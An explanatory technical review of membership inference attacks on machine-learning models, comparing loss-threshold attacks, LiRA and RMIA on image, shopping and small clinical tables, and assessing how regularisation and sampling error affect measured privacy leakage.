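Measures against overfitting reduced the exposure but did not remove it. After 1,000 rounds of training, the MNIST network classified 97% of training images and 96% of new ones correctly, and the attack found its selected records in 6% of cases. After 10,000 rounds, the accuracies were 99% and 98%, still one point apart, but the attack found its selected records in 74% of cases. An L2 penalty on large weights cut the number of selected images from 52 to one. The paper gives conflicting figures for how exposed that image remained under this penalty, with 34% of models in the introduction and 4% in the results. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the attack identified the image in 55% of the models that had trained on it.

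An attacker also doesn't always need to query the record itself. For one person in the Adult table, a direct query never gave a confident answer. Long and colleagues searched for artificial records to which models gave a higher probability of that person's class if the person had been in the training data. Combining the answers to 15 such queries identified the person in 14% of the models trained on their record, with no false alarms, a leak that a test querying only real records would miss.

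### How LiRA judges each record by its own standard

LiRA, by Carlini and colleagues, extends the comparison with reference models to every record. It asks how the model would probably treat this record if it had trained on it, and how if it had not:

1. **Train models with and without the record.** The attacker draws many random subsets of similar data, arranged so that each record is in half of them, and trains a model on each. The main experiments used 256 models for most datasets. One set of models serves for all the records.
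2. **Transform the confidence.** For each model, the attacker takes p, the probability given to the record's true class, and computes log(p/(1−p)).
3. **Fit two bell curves.** One describes the transformed values from the models that trained on the record, and the other the values from the models that did not. Each curve needs only a mean and a variance.
4. **Take the ratio.** The attacker queries the target model, transforms its answer in the same way, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve. A ratio above a chosen threshold means "member".

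The transformation is necessary because probabilities cannot exceed 1, so they bunch up there and do not follow a bell curve. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same, but their transformed values are 4.6 and 9.2. Fitting bell curves lets the attacker estimate very low false positive rates from a limited number of models. An attacker who only counted how many of 256 models exceeded a value could not measure a rate below one in 256, or about 0.4%.

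By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test of a record has a higher TPR at the same FPR than a threshold on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces the model to a single number and assumes that number is normally distributed.

The typical patient H and the unusual patient J from the earlier example show the difference from the loss attack. Suppose all four curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the target model gives H's true outcome a probability of 97% and J's true outcome 60%.

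| | Patient H | Patient J |
|---|---|---|
| Typical probability without the record | 97% | 10% |
| Typical probability with the record | 97% | 70% |
| The same two values, transformed | 3.48 and 3.48 | −2.20 and 0.85 |
| Target model's probability | 97% | 60% |
| Loss attack, threshold 0.20 | Loss 0.03: member | Loss 0.51: non-member |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 27 |

H's ratio is 1 whatever the model's answer, because training on H changes nothing. J's ratio is high because a model that had never seen J would hardly ever give the true outcome a probability of 60%. A loss threshold flags easy records as members first, and many of those are non-members.

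Carlini and colleagues compared the two attacks on several datasets, measuring the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Dataset | Loss attack | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Purchase100 | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Texas100 | 0.1% | 33.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the loss attack was no better than guessing at any FPR below 20%, though it was good at recognising non-members: all of the 1% of records with the highest loss were non-members. The loss attack and LiRA were much closer in average accuracy, at 59.4% and 63.8%. A later version of Long and colleagues' attack, which targets the most isolated 10% of records, was right only 53.5% of the time and so ranks last of the three by average advantage, but it found 2.2% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

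Giving each record its own threshold raised the TPR on Purchase100 from 0.0% to 2.7%, and the transformation and bell curves together raised it to 4.1%. A version of LiRA that needs less compute trains only models without the record and tests whether the target model's confidence in the record is unusually high by comparison. On CIFAR-10 it found 7.1% of members, compared with 8.4% for the full version.

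Carlini and colleagues tested which records are exposed by adding 1,000 foreign images to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and measuring how far apart the two bell curves were for each image. The curves nearly coincided for most ordinary CIFAR-10 images and were somewhat further apart for similar images from another collection. They were furthest apart for images with deliberately wrong labels, because a model can learn a wrong label only from that image. In a hospital table, a patient with a mistyped outcome would plausibly be exposed for the same reason.

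### Outliers in models that do not overfit much

Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, asked what exposed records have in common after a developer has taken measures against overfitting. They ran the loss attack at an FPR of 1% on their best CIFAR-10 network and examined the members it flagged. They had trained the network with a penalty on large weights and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

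On a map of the network's internal representation of the images, these members lay mainly at the edges of their classes. They included a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird in a large sky and a truck with people riding on it. The network relied on class-defining features for typical images, but often on incidental details, such as the net or the people, for the flagged ones. Khalil and colleagues conclude that the network memorises such details because the general pattern of the class does not fit these images. They suspect that clear images with odd features are more exposed than blurred ones, which offer little to memorise.

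The explanation is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The network classified 99.85% of training images and 91.78% of new ones correctly, a gap of 8 points, and the loss attack had an advantage of 15 points, which is far from zero. The loss attack is also poor at finding exposed records. If it performed as badly at low false positive rates here as it did for Carlini and colleagues, many of the flagged images were ordinary members with a low loss. The neighbour counts and the experiment with foreign images support the explanation more strongly, and they point to unusual records by different methods.

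Khalil and colleagues also trained networks on Purchase100. A weight penalty and dropout lowered the loss attack's advantage from 13.9 to 3.7 points, while accuracy on new records fell from 87.5% to 87.1%. Differential privacy at ε = 2.38 lowered the advantage to 0.7 points, but accuracy fell to 61.2%. The researchers measured only average success, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the defences protected the most exposed shoppers.

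A developer who knows which records are exposed could delete them and retrain the model, but the researchers leave open whether this would create new risks for the remaining records. Another option is to limit how much any one record can influence training. Carlini and colleagues found that combining this limit with a very small amount of noise made LiRA no better than guessing on CIFAR-10, although the formal privacy guarantee was too weak to ensure any protection.

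### LiRA against better-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that the original LiRA experiments exaggerate the danger because the models overfitted. When they recreated the CIFAR-10 set-up, the average loss was 71 times as high on new images (0.2272) as on training images (0.0032), although the accuracy gap was only 6 points.

They then trained the models with stronger measures against overfitting. For images, they used more random alterations, dropout, usually a larger weight penalty, and sometimes transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on a large general collection. For Purchase100, they used 50% dropout and doubled the weight penalty. GTSRB is a collection of traffic sign photographs. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, with thresholds still chosen on the target model.

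| Dataset and training | Accuracy on new records | Loss on new records ÷ training loss | Loss attack | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 93.6% | 71.0 | 0.10% | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 94.1% | 1.88 | 0.11% | 2.72% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised, transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.11% | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 69.3% | 10.16 | 0.10% | 15.79% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 68.2% | 1.50 | 0.16% | 3.10% |
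| GTSRB, original | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| GTSRB, regularised, transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Purchase100, original | 94.9% | 1.70 | 0.10% | 4.49% |
| Purchase100, regularised | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.10% | 0.83% |

Better training weakened LiRA in every case, often without any loss of accuracy. On the best traffic sign model, LiRA did no better than guessing. On Purchase100, the number of members it found fell from about 449 to 83 per 10,000 at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, and from 52 to two per 10,000 at an FPR of 0.001%.

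In every row, the loss attack stayed close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. It could not distinguish the Purchase100 model that exposed 4.49% of its members to LiRA from the one that exposed 0.83%. An auditor who runs only the loss attack would therefore miss both the leakage in the first model and the reduction in the second.

### What the attacker can conclude about one person

Jebreel and Sánchez also tested LiRA with thresholds that an outside attacker could get from shadow models. They treated each of their 256 models as the target in turn and set its threshold to the median of the thresholds from the other 255. They aimed for an FPR of 0.001% and calculated precision at three priors.

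| Dataset and training | Members found | Precision, prior 50% | Precision, prior 10% | Precision, prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 3.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 0.22% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised, transfer learning | 0.08% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Purchase100, original | 0.52% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 89.9% |
| Purchase100, regularised | 0.019% | 96.6% | 81.1% | 57.7% |

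With thresholds chosen on the target, precision was 100% in every case because the thresholds allowed no false positives. With the shadow thresholds, the FPR for the regularised CIFAR-10 models averaged 0.033%, or 33 times the intended rate. The FPR varied so much between models that a few badly fitting thresholds probably account for most of the excess.

These results weaken the case that LiRA can prove someone's membership, but its answers can still cause harm. At a prior of 10%, a shopper flagged by LiRA on the regularised Purchase100 model has an 81% chance of being a member. That would be poor evidence in court, but more than enough for the recruitment agency in DARE UK's example. Jebreel and Sánchez themselves accept that moderate precision can give an attacker targets for further investigation.

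Even a low FPR may not apply to the person concerned. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an FPR calculated from the pooled scores of many people is not the FPR for each of them. For example, among 100 people, an attack might wrongly flag one person 10% of the time and the others never. Its pooled FPR would be 0.1%, but a positive result for that one person would be much weaker evidence of membership than this figure suggests. Measuring the rate for each person takes many shadow models, often more than researchers can practically train.

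### Different runs expose different people

If some records were inherently exposed, an attack should identify the same ones each time the model is retrained. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their regularised CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random choices in training and in splitting the data. They counted a record as flagged in a run if LiRA detected it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it.

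At an FPR of 0.001%, two runs agreed on about half of the records that either had flagged. Across all 12 runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 of the 50,000 images at least once, but only 367 of those (7.6%) every time. That share was 15.2% at an FPR of 0.1%. When the researchers also varied the architecture and training method, it fell as low as 2.5% at an FPR of 0.001%.

*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports similar instability across a range of attacks on a set of 30,000 records. For most attacks, as the researchers combined more runs, the number of members found in every run fell below 50 at an FPR of 1% and below 10 at 0.1%. The loss attack involves no random choices, so it always flagged the same records, whether or not they were members. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports the same problem in language models,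 where the random order of the training data could change whether an attack labeled a given text a member.

LiRA's ranking of records is more stable than the set of records it flags. When Jebreel and Sánchez ranked all 50,000 images by how far apart LiRA's scores were with and without the record, the rankings from different runs had a correlation of about 0.83. Two runs shared on average 330 of their 500 most exposed images. About 90% of the records that dropped out of the top 1% in some run were still in the top 6%. A small group of records therefore tends to be at high risk, but which of them cross a strict threshold depends partly on chance.

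This instability matters more to a developer than to an attacker. A developer who tests one training run and deletes the flagged records will miss others that the next run exposes. An attacker targets only the released model, and the people it exposes are still at risk even if another run might have protected them.

### The loss ratio as a warning sign

Jebreel and Sánchez propose a check that takes much less computation. It divides the average loss on new records by the average loss on training records. Across 41 training configurations, models with a higher ratio were generally more vulnerable to LiRA, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable than the rest.

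The ratio can be a better guide than the loss gap to how many members an attack will find. LiRA found 10.3% of members in the original CIFAR-10 model, which had a loss gap of 0.22, but 3.1% in the regularised CIFAR-100 model, which had a gap of 0.40. The CIFAR-10 model's training loss was close to zero, which shows in the ratio but not in the gap.

A loss ratio below 2 does not guarantee safety. The original Purchase100 model had a ratio of 1.70, yet LiRA found 4.49% of its members, more than in the regularised CIFAR-10 model, whose ratio was 1.88. The limit of 2 also does not carry over to regression. With squared loss, the ratio is the square of r, the ratio of typical errors in the bell-curve formula. A loss ratio of 2 therefore means an r of 1.41, which gives the simple error attack an advantage of about 17 points. A low ratio can also come from a model that has learned very little. With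 an extreme weight penalty, one CIFAR-10 network reached a ratio of 1.00 but was right on only 19% of new images.

A ratio close to 1 also cannot rule out a few exposed people, because it is a ratio of averages. Suppose that 9,990 of 10,000 patients have a loss of 0.30 whether or not the model trained on them. The other ten have a loss of 0.01 after training, while new patients like them have a loss of 5. The average loss is 0.300 on the training data and 0.305 on new patients, a ratio of 1.02. LiRA could probably identify all ten, because the model would almost never give them such a low loss unless it had trained on them.

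### How much risk is left

Neither side disputes that unusual records are at higher risk, or that an average can conceal them. They disagree about how many people a carefully trained model exposes and how sure an attacker can be. Jebreel and Sánchez have the better evidence on both points, because they tested the same attack on the same kinds of data before and after reducing overfitting. Applying the original LiRA figures to a well-regularised model would overstate the danger, in some cases more than tenfold.

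Their results do not show that the risk disappears, because the traffic sign model was the only one on which LiRA did no better than guessing. On the regularised Purchase100 model, LiRA's TPR was still eight times its FPR at an FPR of 0.1%, where the loss attack found no members. LiRA is also not the strongest attack possible. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports an attack whose TPR at low FPRs is more than 25% higher than that of strong earlier attacks.

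Training time limits who could carry out such an attack. Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 29 hours on one graphics card to train 256 small image networks. Models for a table of a few thousand rows usually train much faster, so training time would protect such a table less. Jebreel and Sánchez also warn that scarce data or rare classes can bring back the loss gaps that LiRA uses. Purchase100 has almost 200,000 rows, far more than many medical tables, so results on it may understate the risk to patients in a small study.

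## How do metric-based attacks perform on models trained on tables?

Metric-based attacks work well against tabular models that have memorised their training records, but hardly better than guessing against models that have not. Most experiments on overfitting used photographs or very wide tables of shopping and hospital records with up to 100 classes. Pêra and colleagues object that such tables need complex models and are weak evidence about simpler tasks. They tested the attacks on nine tables, most with a few dozen columns and some with only a few hundred rows.

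### Nine tables and six kinds of model

The researchers set aside half of each table as data for the attacker and split the other half into training records (75%) and new records (25%). The counts below follow from that split.

| Table | What the model predicts | Columns | Classes | Training records | New records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallstone | Whether a patient has gallstones | 38 | 2 | 119 | 40 |
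| Cirrhosis | Survival of patients with liver disease | 17 | 3 | 156 | 53 |
| Student Performance | Achievement at school | 30 | 3 | 243 | 81 |
| Covid | Outcome of the illness | 29 | 3 | 1,002 | 334 |
| Dropout Success | Whether a student drops out | 36 | 3 | 1,659 | 553 |
| Locations | Type of person, from places visited | 446 | 30 | 1,878 | 627 |
| Half Million | Lifestyle category | 28 | 12 | about 5,950 | about 1,980 |
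| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 13 | 2 | 10,911 | 3,637 |
| Purchases-20 | Shopping style | 600 | 20 | 18,167 | 6,056 |

They trained six kinds of model on each table: logistic regression, naive Bayes (which treats the columns as independent), a decision tree, a random forest (which averages many trees), XGBoost (which adds up many trees built in sequence) and a small neural network. They searched only coarsely for good settings for the undefended models, but searched more finely for the defended ones and added measures against overfitting, such as shallower trees, penalties and early stopping.

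They ran the four metric-based attacks on the undefended models. For comparison, they ran two shadow-model attacks, each with a single shadow model, as well as LiRA and RMIA. RMIA compares a record with other records from the population and counts how many look less like members. LiRA and RMIA used up to 256 reference models per table, or up to 64 for the three largest tables.

### The advantage that the accuracy gaps imply

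Pêra and colleagues plot the results of the metric-based attacks for each kind of model but do not list them for each dataset. They list every model's accuracy on training records and on new records, and the difference is the advantage of the correctness rule. The next table gives this difference for XGBoost and logistic regression.

| Table | XGBoost accuracy, training / new | Advantage, XGBoost | Advantage, defended XGBoost | Advantage, logistic regression |
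|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallstone | 100% / 80.00% | 20.0 points | 11.2 points | 15.0 points |
| Cirrhosis | 99.36% / 69.81% | 29.6 points | 5.2 points | 9.8 points |
| Student Performance | 100% / 60.49% | 39.5 points | 16.0 points | 16.0 points |
| Covid | 99.70% / 68.86% | 30.8 points | 7.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Dropout Success | 100% / 74.50% | 25.5 points | 9.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Locations | 100% / 58.69% | 41.3 points | 32.5 points | 44.7 points |
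| Half Million | 100% / 66.45% | 33.6 points | 33.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Adult | 90.90% / 86.33% | 4.6 points | 0.6 points | −1.3 points |
| Purchases-20 | 100% / 83.55% | 16.5 points | 12.2 points | 11.7 points |
| **Median** | | **29.6 points** | **11.2 points** | **9.8 points** |

Among the other undefended models, the median is 20.7 points for random forests, 15.2 for decision trees, 11.1 for neural networks and 3.4 for naive Bayes.

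Pêra and colleagues conclude that the performance of metric-based attacks peaks where models overfit and comes close to zero where they generalise well. This was inevitable for the correctness rule, because its advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. The finding is more informative about the other three attacks, which use probabilities and could in principle have done much better than that gap.

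On XGBoost, the loss, confidence and modified entropy attacks apparently did not do much better than the correctness rule. The paper gives a median of between 65% and 70% for each attack, in a passage about membership advantage. These figures cannot be advantages, because the correctness rule's median advantage is about 30 points and the axis of the paper's chart ends at 50. They make sense as accuracies, since an advantage of 29.6 points corresponds to an accuracy of 64.8%, and an advantage of 40 points to 70%. If they are accuracies, the three attacks added at most about 10 points of advantage to what an attacker learns from right and wrong answers alone.

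The paper also describes setting the thresholds for these three attacks with Salem and colleagues' random records or with a shadow model that gives a separate threshold for each class, but it doesn't specify whether the results used either method. The attacks might have done better with better thresholds. This uncertainty doesn't affect the implied advantages in the table, since the correctness rule has no threshold.

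### Why XGBoost memorises a table and logistic regression often cannot

XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. The undefended models had 100 or 400 trees, each up to six, eight or ten levels deep. A tree with six levels can sort records into 64 groups, about one for every two training patients in Gallstone. The settings kept single trees from making very small groups. But a patient belongs to a different group in each tree, and hundreds of overlapping groups can together identify almost anyone. The model can therefore keep correcting its errors until none are left, whether they came from a real pattern or from chance.

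Adult is the exception, with a training accuracy of 90.9%. It has only 13 columns for 10,911 people, so many of their records must be very similar. If two people have the same attributes but incomes on either side of $50,000, no model can classify both correctly.

Logistic regression learns one weight per column, or one set of weights per class if there are more than two classes. On Adult it learns about 14 numbers from 10,911 people, far too few to store facts about individuals. On Half Million it learns about 340 numbers from 5,950 people, and the attack's advantage is 1.1 points.

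This protection depends on how many columns and classes the table has relative to its rows. Locations has 446 columns and 30 classes, so logistic regression had more than 13,000 weights for 1,878 people. It classified every training record correctly and gave the attacker 44.7 points, more than XGBoost did. It also fitted Gallstone and Purchases-20 perfectly. The undefended version had no penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. A developer who chooses logistic regression because it is simple should first compare the number of weights with the number of rows.

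### What the defences changed

The defences reduced the correctness rule's median advantage against XGBoost from 29.6 to 11.2 points. On most tables they did not lower accuracy. On new records from Cirrhosis, Dropout Success, Locations and Purchases-20, the defended models were 1.5 to 4.5 points more accurate than the undefended ones. On Gallstone, accuracy fell by 15 points, but that is a difference of six patients out of 40.

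The defences failed on Half Million, where the XGBoost model still had a training accuracy of 98.9% and an attack advantage of 33.1 points, almost as much as without them. Developers usually choose the settings that predict best on held-out data, but the Half Million result shows that a model tuned this way can still memorise its training data.

A model can also have a small gap because it has learned little. Pêra and colleagues trained some models with federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their records. The median gap for the federated XGBoost models was only 7.7 points. On Locations the gap was 2.7 points, but the model was right about only 20.4% of new people, compared with 58.7% for the undefended model. On Purchases-20, federated learning reduced accuracy from 83.6% to 31.2%.

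### Forty patients are too few

The reported accuracies correspond to whole numbers of people, such as 32 of 40 for XGBoost on Gallstone, so they appear to come from a single random split. Another split would have given somewhat different figures. The accuracy on new records has sampling error, which is large in small tables, while the accuracy on training records has none because it covers every member.

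On Gallstone, each new patient can change the attack's advantage by 2.5 points. The standard error of the 20-point advantage is about 6 points, so the true value could easily be between 8 and 32. The standard error is also about 6 points on Cirrhosis and 5 on Student Performance, but only 2.5 on Covid and 0.5 on Purchases-20.

Results are even less certain for attacks that a tester must also run on a sample of members. Pêra and colleagues tested their attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which for Gallstone means about 40 of each. If a loss attack's true flagging rate is 80% for members and 50% for non-members, the measured advantage has a standard error of about 10 points, so a tester could easily measure 20 or 40 points instead of the true 30.

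Sampling error probably also explains the negative advantage of logistic regression on Adult. Logistic regression had a gap of −1.3 points on this table and naive Bayes had a gap of −1.1, so the 3,637 new people were perhaps a little easier to classify than the training set.

The paper also reports the TPR at an FPR of 1%. But 1% of the non-members is less than half a person on Gallstone, and less than one person on Cirrhosis and Student Performance. The figures for these datasets either come from attacks with no false positives or are interpolated between two points on the ROC curve, so they cannot show whether an attacker could identify a few people with confidence.

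### LiRA did worse than counting right answers

Pêra and colleagues report AUCs for the other attacks. Most are close to 50%, and the researchers conclude that attacks on tabular data generally perform poorly. To compare an AUC with an advantage, we need to put both on the same scale.

If the attack's scores follow a bell curve for members and another for non-members, Jälkö and colleagues give the formula

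AUC = Φ((mean for members − mean for non-members) / √(variance for members + variance for non-members))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If both curves have the same standard deviation and their means are D standard deviations apart, this becomes Φ(D/√2), and the best threshold has an advantage of 2Φ(D/2) − 1. An AUC of 60% then means that D is 0.36 and the advantage is about 14 points. An AUC of 55% means about 7 points, and 70% about 29.

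The correctness rule gives one TPR and one FPR, not bell curves of scores, so its ROC plot has a single point. The area under the straight lines joining that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) is ½ + advantage/2, so an advantage of 30 points corresponds to an AUC of 65%.

This conversion helps explain two cases that Pêra and colleagues present as exceptions to the link between overfitting and attack success. On Dropout Success, LiRA had an AUC of almost 60% although the gap was only 12.6 points. An AUC of 60% corresponds to an advantage of about 14 points, which is close to what an attacker would get from the gap alone, so this case is not an exception.

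The other case is a random forest on Locations with an accuracy gap of 41% and an AUC of 50.7% under LiRA. In the paper's accuracy table, however, that forest has a gap of 45.2 points, and XGBoost has the gap of 41.3. With either number, the correctness rule would have had an advantage of more than 40 points, while LiRA was barely better than guessing.

The pattern on Locations also appears on other datasets. The next table compares LiRA with the correctness rule on each dataset, averaged over the six undefended models. The LiRA figures are for its online version, which uses reference models trained with and without each record.

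| Table | Average accuracy gap | AUC of the correctness rule | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallstone | 17.0 points | 58.5% | 51.6% |
| Cirrhosis | 18.3 points | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| Student Performance | 29.6 points | 64.8% | 50.0% |
| Covid | 13.0 points | 56.5% | 48.2% |
| Dropout Success | 10.4 points | 55.2% | 59.1% |
| Locations | 37.7 points | 68.8% | 58.3% |
| Half Million | 13.2 points | 56.6% | 54.2% |
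| Adult | 0.8 points | 50.4% | 50.9% |
| Purchases-20 | 13.4 points | 56.7% | 53.2% |

LiRA did worse than the correctness rule on seven of the nine tables, although it needs many extra models and the rule needs none. Anyone who can run LiRA can also check whether a prediction is right, so the models leak at least as much as the correctness rule reveals. LiRA's low AUCs must therefore come at least partly from how the attack worked in this study, and they do not show that the models leak little.

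On Student Performance, the six models had gaps between 10 and 52 points, yet the version of LiRA that uses only models trained without the record had an AUC of 49.4% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With 81 members and 81 non-members, the AUC of even random scores would vary by about 4.5 points from model to model. Such a small spread is hard to explain unless the attack gave nearly every record the same score, in which case it wasn't a meaningful test. Pêra and colleagues suggest that the online attacks may have needed more target records.

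LiRA can do far better on tables. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* attacked boosted trees trained on Purchase100, the 100-class version of the shopping data, using 250 trees and varying only the depth.

| Maximum depth | AUC, LiRA | AUC, RMIA | TPR at 0.01% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 0.01% FPR, RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 98.6% | 3.9% | 19.7% |
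| 7 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 3.8% | 23.1% |

Deeper trees leaked more, as one would expect, since they can form smaller groups. Having a hundred classes probably makes the attack easier. The setting also favours the attacker because each reference model trained on a random half of the table that the target's training data came from, whereas the attacker in Pêra and colleagues' study had separate data.

Jälkö and colleagues show that reusing one table this way exaggerates the result. Overlapping training sets produce similar models, so the scores vary less than they would if each training set were a fresh draw from the population. When each set contains half of the table, the variance is about half what it should be, and the formula above gives too high an AUC. A rough correction would lower an AUC of 93.8% to about 86%, and one of 98.9% to about 95%. Strictly, the correction applies only to single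 records, and it assumes that all of the variation comes from the choice of data. Even 86% is well above the 48% to 59% in the earlier table.

### Attacks that ranked people the wrong way round

Several shadow-model attacks had AUCs well below 50%. The attack that uses the model's probabilities averaged 38.5% on Locations and 42.4% on Purchases-20. Purchases-20 has over 6,000 non-members, so chance would move an AUC by only about half a point. The attack must have learned a real difference between members and non-members and applied it backwards. An attacker who reversed the scores on Locations would have an AUC of 61.5%, so these low AUCs are not evidence that the models are safe.

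On XGBoost, the same attack had a median accuracy of almost 70% but a much lower AUC. Pêra and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy overstates how well the attack works. Another explanation is that the attack's threshold was well placed but the attack ranked the records on either side of it poorly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an accuracy of 70% is an advantage of 40 points, and a low AUC does not reduce that advantage.

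The researchers also report that attacks work better if the attacker trains a different kind of model from the target. They tested six attacks on the Cirrhosis dataset, with six kinds of target and six kinds of attacker's model. With about 53 members and 53 non-members, chance alone shifts an AUC by 5 or 6 points, and the best of six noisy figures will usually belong to one of the five models that do not match the target. If the choice of model made no difference, the matching one would come first in about six of the 36 comparisons, and it came first in nine. The results show that an attacker who guesses the wrong kind of model can sometimes still succeed, but not that a mismatch helps.

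### Tree models on small health tables

In a larger experiment on tree-based models, Preen and Smith (2025) found a much closer link between the gap and LiRA's success. Their paper, *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, describes attacks on decision trees, random forests and XGBoost trained on six tables, most of them about health and some with only a few hundred or a few thousand patients. They tried about 73,600 combinations of table, algorithm and settings, with 100 shadow models for each attack.

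For XGBoost, LiRA's AUC had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the train-test accuracy gap but only 0.27 with accuracy on new records. More accurate models were thus not much more exposed, so developers can reduce the risk with little loss of performance. On one table, leaving out the riskiest settings for random forests lowered the model's best attainable AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13.

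The same settings tended to be risky on every table. Preen and Smith learned simple rules from one table of patients and used them to predict which settings would be among the riskiest fifth on the other five tables. The rules were right 91% to 95% of the time. Deep trees, many trees and leaves with few records raised the risk. For forests, so did training every tree on all of the records instead of a random sample. By these rules, half of the undefended XGBoost settings that Pêra and colleagues allowed are high risk because they use the smaller minimum leaf size.

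The rules don't show how large the risk is in absolute terms, and the small tables again make this hard to measure. Preen and Smith tested whether attacks found more members at an FPR of 1% than chance would explain. The attacks did so in only 451 of the 73,600 combinations (0.6%), and at an FPR of 0.1% in only 97. With a few hundred non-members, an FPR of 1% allows only a few false positives, and an attack has to find many members before its result can be distinguished from chance.

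The share of members among the 1% of records about which LiRA was most confident almost always differed significantly from the share among the 1% about which it was least confident. The models did leak, but the tables were too small for the leakage to be detected at a low FPR.

### Patient groups and pretrained models

In Pêra and colleagues' study, logistic regression did well on tables with few columns, but that result concerns single records. Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, tried to find out which groups of patients a model had learned from. Their target was LORIS, a six-input logistic regression, available on a US government website, that predicts whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy.

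The attackers had six public groups of patients, with between 35 and 964 people in each. They trained many models on different combinations of these groups, then trained a classifier to identify which groups a model had been trained on. With enough access to the model, they could detect even the group of 35 within training sets of hundreds to thousands of patients. Averaging many models from repeated cross-validation, a common way to make predictions more stable, made the groups easier to detect.

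One patient hardly changes a model's six weights, but 35 patients with rare tumours can shift them in the same direction. A loss threshold applied to single patients would not detect this. But if the developers used whole groups, anyone who learns that a group was in the training data also learns that each of its patients was.

Pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN and TabICL read the hospital's table as a set of examples each time they make a prediction, instead of training on it. A member is then a record in that set, and the model may be more confident about it because its label is among the examples. In *TabPATE* (2026), attackers could tell members from non-members in all four settings tested, including one in which they saw only the predicted class. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026), which used clinical records of pregnant women,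 the most exposed records were highly vulnerable to a likelihood-ratio attack on both TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2. None of Pêra and colleagues' six kinds of model works this way, so their results should not reassure anyone who uses a pretrained tabular model.

### Single-outs

Pêra and colleagues also asked whether attacks expose single-outs, people with a unique combination of attributes. They chose three tables where it is fairly clear which columns could identify someone. In Covid, these were age, gender, date of first positive test and days in hospital. In Half Million, they were age, gender, state and country. In Dropout Success, they included nationality, gender and whether the student attended in the daytime or the evening. The researchers then counted how many single-outs each attack on the undefended XGBoost models labelled as members.

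| Attack | Covid (330 single-outs) | Dropout Success (8) | Half Million (1,856) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model, predicted class | 99.7% | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| Shadow model, probabilities | 76.7% | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| LiRA, online | 52.4% | 87.5% | 68.6% |
| LiRA, offline | 62.4% | 62.5% | 58.1% |
| RMIA, online | 43.3% | 100% | 100% |
| RMIA, offline | 60.9% | 100% | 99.7% |

The researchers conclude that single-outs are clearly vulnerable, even to attacks that perform poorly overall. But they tested only single-outs that were in the training data, so the percentages are true-positive rates, and the paper gives no false-positive rates. An attack that labeled every record a member would score 100% in all three columns.

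Catching a high share of single-outs can mean little. The XGBoost models for Dropout Success and Half Million classified all of their training records correctly, so the correctness rule would catch every single-out in both tables, but it would also wrongly flag 74.5% of the new students in Dropout Success and 66.5% of the new people in Half Million.

The single-outs are also hard to compare with other members. The Covid test had about 334 members, and 330 of them were single-outs, because hardly any two patients share the same age, gender, date and length of stay. On Half Million, single-outs were about 94% of the members. The percentages for these two tables are therefore close to the attack's TPR for all members, and almost no other members remain for comparison. Dropout Success has plenty of other students but only eight single-outs. A coin toss would flag at least five of eight more than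 a third of the time, and three of the six attacks flagged exactly five.

It remains plausible that single-outs are at higher risk, at least where the model relies on the columns that make them unique. To test this, a researcher would need to run the attack on single-outs and on people with common attributes, with some people in each group who were in the training data and some who were not. If single-outs are at higher risk, the attack's advantage should be larger for them. Pêra and colleagues measured one of the four rates that this comparison needs.

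## What does a near-zero advantage tell someone auditing a tabular model?

A near-zero advantage means that one attack, with one score and one way of choosing the threshold, failed against this model, but another attack may still succeed. A large advantage is much more conclusive, even if other attacks fail. If members and non-members come from the same population, and there are enough of both to rule out chance, the attack can have succeeded only because the model behaves differently on the two groups.

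The advantage of any one attack is a lower limit on the advantage of the best possible attack. An advantage of 30 points is therefore enough to show that a model is unsafe, but when the advantage is near zero, another attack might still do much better. Even if no attack could exceed 3 points, an attacker could still identify 90 of 3,000 training patients with certainty if the model revealed nothing about the others.

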